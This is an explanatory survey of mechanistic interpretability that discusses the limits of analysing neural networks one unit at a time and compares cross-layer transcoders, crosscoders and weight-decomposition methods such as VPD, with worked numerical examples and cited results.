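# Mechanisms spread across layers and units, and the limits of interpreting a neural network one unit at a time

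## What per-unit analysis is and what it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses a neural network's weights and internal activity to explain how it produces its outputs. In much of this research, an analyst picks out small units, describes what each one responds to and what effect it has, and then combines the descriptions. This approach is called per-unit analysis. A unit is any part that the analyst explains separately, such as a neuron, a feature, an attention head or a small circuit. Per-unit analysis has worked well for some behaviours of language models. For others, the mechanism seems to extend over several layers, depend on how units combine, or arise from many weak contributions. In those cases, it is unclear how much a description of any one unit explains.

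### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention module moves information between tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which tokens to draw on. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which in the classic design turns negative sums into zero. The result sets how much of a fixed output vector the neuron contributes.

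Neither component overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If h₀ is a token's starting vector, and A and M are the outputs of the attention modules and MLPs, the stream after two layers is

h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive form as central because it lets an analyst split a model's computation into one contribution per component. But each contribution depends on the ones before it. For example, the second MLP computes M₂ from a stream that already contains A₁, M₁ and A₂.

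### Features and superposition

Neurons were the obvious first choice of unit, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. This is a working hypothesis that fits some representations better than others. Researchers also use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes among the things they call features.

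The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand. Place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
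- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We read each feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the features' original strengths, so two dimensions have carried three features without loss in this case.

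If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 2, the readings are 1, 1 and −2. Setting the negative reading to zero leaves each active feature at half its true strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The reading of one feature can therefore depend on which others are active, but the scheme works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together.

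Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to go round. It has nonetheless shaped the field's main tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a dictionary that learns to rebuild the activations at one place in a model from a few active features. Given an activation h, it computes a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

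‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It is a sparse replacement for one MLP layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input.

### Circuits, attribution graphs and ablation

After identifying units, an analyst looks for circuits. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that jointly produce some behaviour. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to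 the output. Researchers measure success by the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

An attribution graph maps a model's computation on a single prompt in finer detail. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by swapping a model's MLPs for transcoders to make a replacement model, then drawing how the active features contribute to one another and to the output. Error nodes represent what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to the answer "basketball". One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, and the other starts from the name and favours basketball. Such a graph usually contains too many features to take in, so analysts prune it and group features that play the same role on the prompt into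 supernodes.

A graph or circuit is a hypothesis, and the standard test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part of the model to see what changes. The analyst can set the part's activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on a different prompt (a method called activation patching). Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each of the two Michael Jordan paths in turn. Each time, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal and the other path changed comparatively little, as expected if the two run in parallel.

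### The four assumptions

Per-unit analysis assumes that a unit sits in one place in the model, that an analyst can read its role without knowing what else is active, that a few units account for most of an effect, and that the joint effect of several units is close to the sum of their separate effects. Each assumption holds in some cases and fails in others, but papers seldom state them. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should disclose what their causal claims rest on, gives examples of studies that relied on related premises without stating them, such as that features do not break down into simpler ones.

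The first assumption, about location, can fail. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that single neurons in the middle layers of several models respond to French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, ablating one such neuron raised the model's prediction error by 8%, so that neuron did play a part in processing French. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same experiment raised the error by only 0.2%. Shi and colleagues cite this result as a limit on how much causal importance one can infer from a neuron's responses. An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows the failure more plainly. They gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its computation with a separate transcoder for each layer. The graph contained a seven-step path in which every node was a Copenhagen feature. An analyst working layer by layer would describe much the same unit repeatedly without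 learning whether the model recomputes the feature, strengthens it or only carries it along.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether a unit's role depends on the rest of the model. They tested each attention head in two ways. In one test, they ran the model on the original prompt and swapped in the head's activation from an altered prompt. In the other, they ran the altered prompt and restored the head's original activation. A head whose effect did not depend on the rest of the model would score the same both times. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the two tests ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The choice of prompts contributes to this close agreement. The altered prompt differs only in whether one word is singular or plural, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction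 between a head and the rest of the model must be small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

On the Mary-and-John task, with altered prompts in which no name repeats, the correlation fell to 0.509. Restoring one name mover head alone on the altered prompt raised the margin by about 2.6, but removing it on the original prompt lowered the margin by only about 0.3. The contribution of the 118 heads outside the published circuit depended on the state of the circuit. Ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44 with the circuit intact, but raised it by 1.08 with the circuit ablated.

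The evidence on concentration is just as mixed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models to judge factual statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B, which has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, they replaced one neuron's activation with its activation on the opposite kind of statement, and the model's preference for the right verdict fell by 52.7%. In each of the other three models, swapping the activations of a pair of neurons reduced that preference by between 53.9% and 56.6%. The swap adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so removal alone would have a smaller effect, but this is still a large influence for one or two neurons.

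*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and identifies the attention heads that push towards the answer learned in training when a picture conflicts with it. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. In Qwen-VL 7B, by contrast, the group had 21 heads. Ablating all of them changed some answers, and for 85.5% of those, ablating any single head was not enough to change the answer. Ablating one head still weakened the learned answer somewhat, but an analyst who tested heads one at a time and looked only for changed answers would have missed most of the group's effect.

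Within one experiment, additivity can hold for some groups of heads and fail for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the Mary-and-John task to compare the damage from ablating heads together with the sum of the damage from ablating them one by one. The two were about equal for randomly chosen heads, and close for the three main name movers, at 0.28 against 0.30. But GPT-2 small also has eight backup name movers, which can do a similar job. Ablating all eleven heads together reduced the margin by 1.30, while their separate effects added up to only 0.67. Ablating either the main heads or the backups alone does little because the other group can still do the job.

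Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it at the level of whole attention layers, where knocking out one layer caused another to increase its effect. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is a graded response rather than a backup that switches on after damage. When they gradually reduced the signal of their key neurons, most of the later units they tested (68 of 81) responded linearly. Most of these already opposed the key neurons in the undamaged model, and ablation reduced that opposition. Measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this account reasonably well. As they weakened the main name movers in four equal steps, the output of the backups grew in four nearly equal steps. If self-repair is this regular, it may be possible to predict it, but the prediction would concern a pair of units and could not come from measuring either one alone.

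### Why it matters whether they hold

The assumptions matter mostly because of scale. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. They say that features need to be independently interpretable so that nobody has to hold them all in mind at once, which would be impossible. If the four assumptions hold, understanding a model can be divided into a very large number of small, separate tasks. Many people or AI systems could share these tasks and combine the results later.

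If the assumptions fail, every analysis of a single unit can succeed and the network's behavior as a whole can still be unexplained. Suppose eleven analysts each study one of the eleven name movers. Each can correctly measure the damage from removing one head, but their measurements will add up to only about half the damage from removing all the heads together. Testing all 2,047 combinations would fix this for eleven heads, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues regard exhaustive search as intractable for contemporary models.

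Researchers have responded in three broad ways. Some keep the feature as the unit but let a single feature span several layers, as crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders do. Others argue that activations are the wrong thing to decompose, and propose either decomposing the model's weights or training sparser models whose parts are easier to separate. A third group argues that the explanation lies in how units combine. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives some support to this view, reporting that some of the units driving a model's behaviour are themselves products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills.

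## The case for units that span layers

Researchers at Anthropic have made most of the case for keeping the feature as the unit but letting it span several layers. They accept that single-layer analyses often fail, but they attribute this to the dictionaries rather than the idea of a unit. If a model spreads one feature over six layers, six separate dictionaries will each capture a piece or a copy of it, whereas one dictionary covering all six could capture the whole feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal as units that people can interpret in any context, joined by connections that are valid in any context. They say their own graphs fall short because each one is valid for only one prompt.

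### How single-layer dictionaries break up a feature

A feature that an early layer writes to the residual stream can remain there for many layers, so separate SAEs for each layer can find it repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three features. Features 1 and 2 are present in five consecutive layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth of these layers combine them into feature 3, which is active only when both are, and which is still present in the fifth layer. Separate SAEs find 13 features, with features 1 and 2 counted five times each and feature 3 counted three times. In a causal graph of these 13 features, most arrows show only that a feature causes itself one layer later. An ideal dictionary spanning the layers would contain three features, with arrows from features 1 and 2 to feature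 3.

Several layers may also compute a feature jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. In ordinary superposition, a model spreads a feature over several neurons in one layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, neurons in neighbouring layers can share a feature in the same way. The later layer's MLP reads a stream that includes the earlier one's output, but if that output doesn't affect how it computes the feature, the two MLPs work in parallel, like one wide layer. Lindsey and colleagues think this is natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. A dictionary for either layer alone would then capture only part of the feature.

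Amplifying a feature can also produce duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream's vector grows exponentially in size from layer to layer. Each module divides the vector by a measure of its size before reading it, so a feature written by an early layer becomes fainter as the vector grows. To keep the feature strong enough to read, the model has to write it again, and a single-layer dictionary records each rewriting as a new feature. This helps explain the seven-step path of Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the same prompt with features that span layers, the path collapsed into features in layer 1.

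### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose features read from and write to several layers at once. Let aₗ be a token's activation at layer l. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths, z, from all the layers together:

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

Here Eₗ holds the directions in which the features read layer l, b is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds every layer from the same list:

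âₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

Each feature has one strength but a separate output direction for each layer. It therefore counts as the same feature wherever it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes along the way. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖

where Dₗ,ᵢ is the direction that feature i writes at layer l. The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its output directions. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of five layers therefore costs as much as five single-layer features of the same strength and length. This makes the loss comparable with the summed loss of separate SAEs, and it means that a crosscoder gets no discount for merging duplicates. It gains only by freeing dictionary entries for other features.

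The variants differ in what a feature may read and what it has to rebuild:

- **Acausal:** a feature reads all the layers and rebuilds all of them. Its strength can depend on layers that come after some of those it writes to, so it does not follow the order of the model's computation.
- **Weakly causal:** a feature reads one layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones.
- **Strictly causal:** a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts only what the model computes from there on. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

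In preliminary work, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. This is good evidence that many of the separate SAEs' features represented structure that the layers share.

A crosscoder feature has weights in all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with one million features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with one million features each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. It needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model's activity on a token, but part of that advantage comes from the counting method, because a feature active in ten layers counts once in a crosscoder and up to ten times in separate SAEs.

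Restricting the crosscoder reduced the benefit. Weakly causal crosscoders, which suit circuit analysis better, used dictionary entries three to four times less efficiently than acausal ones, although they used computation slightly more efficiently. Lindsey and colleagues also confined each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss changed at a fairly steady rate, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. The shared structure therefore seems to extend over many distances, not only between adjacent layers.

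The features give more ambiguous evidence. Most features wrote most strongly to one layer and faded on either side of it, often gradually. Their directions also drifted substantially between layers, which suggests that the model doesn't just carry them along unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues point out that gradual growth could reflect either cross-layer superposition or a feature that one layer computes and the next amplifies. It is also disputed how much crosscoder features depend on many layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found that a feature's strength depends on only about two layers on average.

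### From transcoders to cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream shows what a model represents at each layer, but not how it computes one feature from others. Circuit analysis needs a dictionary of those computations, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to provide one in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Circuits are harder to trace with SAEs because the MLP's nonlinear neurons lie between earlier and later features, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces those neurons, leaving each feature's own activation function as the only nonlinearity in the MLP's place.

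A CLT adds the ability to write to later layers. Let xₗ be the residual stream that the CLT reads at layer l, and let yₗ be the output of that layer's MLP. The strengths of the layer's features are

zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

where JumpReLU keeps any number above a learned threshold and turns the rest into zero. The CLT predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and of all the layers before it:

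ŷₗ = D₁→ₗz₁ + D₂→ₗz₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗzₗ

An ordinary transcoder would keep only the last term. The CLT is trained jointly on all layers to minimise

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖zᵢ)

The second sum runs over the features of every layer, c is a constant, and Dᵢ is all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end. Tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off near one, so the penalty is close to the number of active features.

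Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, the CLT's penalises features less for spanning layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the crosscoder's loss adds the lengths to get 4, while the CLT's loss uses the length of the joined vector, which is √4, or 2. Many CLT features write to several layers, but this is weak evidence that the model is organised that way, because training favours such features.

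CLTs are also large. Every layer needs separate output weights for each later layer, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CLT-Forge* that a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model with about one billion parameters, would have about 27 billion parameters if it had 48 features per dimension of the residual stream.

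### From replacement model to attribution graph

A trained CLT can replace a model's MLPs, producing a replacement model that keeps the original attention modules. Errors can accumulate in this model because each layer reads a residual stream that earlier errors have altered.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in two ways. First, at every layer and token, they add back the CLT's error, which is the real MLP output minus the CLT's prediction. Second, they freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the numbers by which the model divides the stream to normalise it. Both keep the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

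The local model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly. Once the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed, everything between one feature's output and a later feature's input is linear, so the contributions to a feature add together and can be cleanly separated by cause. The exact match is no evidence that the features are good, because the added errors would guarantee it even for a badly trained CLT. It also does not show that the two models would respond alike to a change, which only perturbation tests can establish.

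The attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the active features at each token, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (their starting vectors), the errors, and the candidate outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = zₛ × wₛ→ₜ

where zₛ is the source's activation and wₛ→ₜ is the virtual weight between the two features. For two features on the same token, the simplest route runs directly along the residual stream. To find its weight, the analyst adds up the vectors that the source writes before the target reads the stream, then multiplies the sum by the target's reading direction.

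A small case shows how this works. Suppose that the residual stream has two dimensions, and ignore normalisation. The source reads at layer 3 and has an activation of 2. For each unit of activation, it adds (0.5, 0) to the output of MLP 3, (0.3, 0.2) to that of MLP 4 and (0.1, 0.6) to that of MLP 5. The target reads the stream at layer 5, just before MLP 5 acts, with the reading direction (1, 0.5). Only the first two vectors reach it, and they add up to (0.8, 0.2). The calculation is then:

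- virtual weight: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9
- edge: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

If the target also receives 0.6 from the token's embedding and −0.4 from an error node, its total input is 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.0. If this is above the target's threshold, its activation is 2.0, and the three edges account for all of it.

With per-layer transcoders, the same source could write only to MLP 3, and its edge to the target would be 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The other 0.8 would have to come from a separate feature in layer 4, which would add a node and a step to the graph. A CLT can include that step in a single edge.

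Edges between different tokens work the same way, but they pass through attention heads. Suppose the source is on an earlier token, and a head in layer 5 copies that token's vector to the target's token with an attention weight of 0.5. If this is the only route, the edge is half as large, at 0.9. The graph includes the effect of that weight but does not explain why it was 0.5. This sometimes leaves out the most important part of the mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that "Aunt" came before it, which would be why the model attends to that token. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, supports graphs from a group called OpenMOSS that add interpretable attention units for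 Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last stage is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the small case, the absolute inputs to the target are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the source's share is 1.8/2.8, or 64%. If the target in turn supplies half of the input to the model's answer, this path gives the source an influence of 32% on the answer. If A is the table of all these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of every length, is

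B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then drops the weakest edges between them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

Pruning more of the graph makes it easier to read but leaves less explained, so how much to prune is a matter of judgement. A completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input the graph explains. On a prompt that the model completes with an invented acronym, a light setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

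### How well the 2025 models scored

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of several sizes for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Within each model, larger CLTs did better. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The Haiku CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. This gap suggests that a more capable model needs a much larger CLT for the same accuracy.

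The full replacement model for the 18-layer model was also tested with no errors added back. With the largest CLT, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The original had completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases were excluded. The test is demanding because one bad prediction at any layer can change the answer. Still, a model that gives a different answer half the time does not fully explain the original, so the graphs use the local version with its error nodes.

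The most direct evidence for units that span layers comes from comparing cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features, 10 million. Ameisen and colleagues list the following scores beside graphs of example prompts. The path length score is for the Copenhagen analogy, and the other two scores are for a sentence ending in "telephone". CLTs also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

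| Score | What it measures | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by influence | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Share of the influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens and not to error nodes | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, counting influential nodes more | 0.80 | 0.78 |

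The completeness scores are almost equal, so the CLT explains each node's immediate inputs only slightly better. Its large lead in replacement score probably comes mostly from having fewer steps. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, two steps preserve 64% of the influence and four preserve 41%, which is roughly the difference between the two replacement scores. The CLT's main advantage depends on whether the steps it leaves out were only repetition. If some of them performed distinct computations in the original model, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

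A CLT has far more parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but it needs fewer features to reach a given score. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. They estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one with five million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

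### Replications and open tools

Other groups have since reproduced the main comparison. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports joint work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They trained both kinds of transcoder for GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of parameters, so each layer of the CLT had a quarter as many features as a per-layer transcoder. The CLTs still generally had better replacement scores for a given number of active features, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers judged that the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

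The same team tested a simpler explanation for the advantage. An MLP may act partly as a linear map, and a CLT's connections to later layers might only be carrying features through that linear part. If so, adding a linear shortcut to each per-layer transcoder should capture much of the benefit with less compute. On GPT-2, the shortcut reduced reconstruction error but did not clearly improve the replacement score. On Llama, it gave some advantage, though less than a CLT did. *The Circuits Research Landscape* therefore lists as open questions why connections across layers help and what they correspond to in the original model. This is a significant gap in the case for units that span layers, because better scores alone do not show that the original model uses those units.

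A stronger test is to apply a CLT to a mechanism that researchers already understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features. The replacement model built from it predicted the same token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time, and many of the influential features were clearly relevant to the task.

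However, these features split the computation differently from the neurons. One promoted answers from about 10 to 30, but only for starting years between 6 and 14. The top-ranked feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. The CLT found relevant parts without anyone specifying them in advance, but some were narrower than the known mechanism and others were cruder.

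Open software has made such checks easier. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds attribution graphs, along with CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used it to reproduce an earlier Anthropic result on two-step recall. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing these with California features changed its top answer to "Sacramento". By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia.

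In 2026, Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge, a library for training CLTs and constructing graphs. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers in about 17 hours on eight H100 chips. It accounted for about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the 2025 scores for the 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ, so the difference is not a direct measure of progress. CLTs and crosscoders have also become standard baselines for new methods, as in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026).

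Scale remains the main practical limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs and single-layer transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The release includes CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters, according to its model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*. For the larger base models, it offers crosscoders that cover only part of the residual stream.

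## The case for a different unit: decomposing weights or training sparser models

CLTs and crosscoders let a feature span several layers, but the feature is still a pattern in the model's activations. Other researchers agree that analysts can explain a model part by part, but argue that activations are the wrong place to look for the parts. Goodfire argues in an explainer that reading a model's activations does not by itself explain the computations that produced them. The weights and the nonlinear functions between them carry out those computations. These researchers have mainly tried splitting the weights of an ordinary model into pieces that each do one job, and training models with so few connections that their parts are simple from the start.

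### The objection to activation features

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) sets out the objection in detail. A transcoder is much wider than the MLP it replaces and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the MLP cannot. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the two work in the same way. In the extreme, a dictionary could give every training example its own feature, which would reproduce the data perfectly but reveal nothing about the model. Real dictionaries have a milder form of this problem, known as feature splitting, in which they tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones as they grow.

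Common evaluations don't rule this out. Shi and colleagues report that on several of them, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs.

Parameter decomposition avoids training a replacement. It rewrites the trained weights as a sum of components, so removing some of them always leaves a network with the original architecture. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the method three aims:

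- the components sum to the original weights
- as few components as possible are necessary to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input
- each component is as simple as possible

The aims limit one another. A single component containing the whole network would meet the first two, but it would not be simple. If every weight were its own component, the components would be very simple, but a typical input would need a huge number of them.

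### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate which components mattered for each input. Goodfire reports that APD was too sensitive to its training settings and too computationally demanding to scale. A component that covers the whole network takes as much memory as the network itself, and a decomposition needs many such components.

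Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed the cost in June 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector points along v, then writes that amount of u. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two subcomponents:

- subcomponent 1: v = (1, 0), u = (2, 1)
- subcomponent 2: v = (0, 1), u = (0, 4)

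For the input (3, 0), subcomponent 1 writes 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3) and subcomponent 2 writes nothing, so we can remove subcomponent 2 without changing the output. For the input (3, 1), subcomponent 2 adds (0, 4), so the output, (6, 7), depends on both. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with ablation. A second network learns to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

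m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training pushes the importances down while requiring the output to stay the same.

Partial ablation matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to a word's score and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could wrongly discard both. Halving A while keeping B lowers the score by 1.5, which shows that both matter.

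Random ablations seldom include the worst combinations, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions using random ablations alone, a deliberate search could find combinations that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser during training to find the values of r that do the most damage, and the decomposition is trained to withstand them. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are needed often, because a single subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms. One subcomponent needed on half of all tokens adds more to the penalty than two that are each needed on a quarter.

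### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They left out the token embeddings and split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these had more than a negligible average importance, and an average token needed about 205. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the retained subcomponents leave out a good deal of what it learned.

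The results were more encouraging when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary. They trained versions with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. By a stricter count, of only those active at least once per million tokens, every version used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary. VPD discourages splitting a mechanism into many narrow copies because subcomponents with low importance may still be switched on during training, and switching on the copies together would make the output too large.

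VPD's subcomponents vary between runs, even though their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their random starting point, matching each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score about 0.01. The reading and writing directions, compared separately, scored about 0.5. Output directions from transcoders trained in the usual way were more similar, at about 0.8 for per-layer transcoders and 0.6 for CLTs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, analysts who start from different runs may describe different parts, and their work would be hard to combine.

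VPD does better than transcoders on a test of whether the pieces behave consistently. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders to preserve the model's final output, with each one reading the original model's activations. The best of these raised the loss by only about 0.2 when tested under the same conditions, but by about 3 when each transcoder read activations that already contained earlier transcoders' errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.6 to 1.0 with all four in place. VPD raised the loss by about 0.3 to 0.4 in every test.

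Weight decomposition can also describe a mechanism that several attention heads share. In the model's second attention layer, several heads attend to recent tokens. VPD traced this behaviour to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both spanning the heads. The first was the only query subcomponent whose ablation greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

But the importances are still not reliable when an optimiser searches for harmful ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimiser ablate only subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 with 20 steps of search, 3.8 with 80 and 40 with 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so ablating the right combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can destroy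 the model's behaviour.

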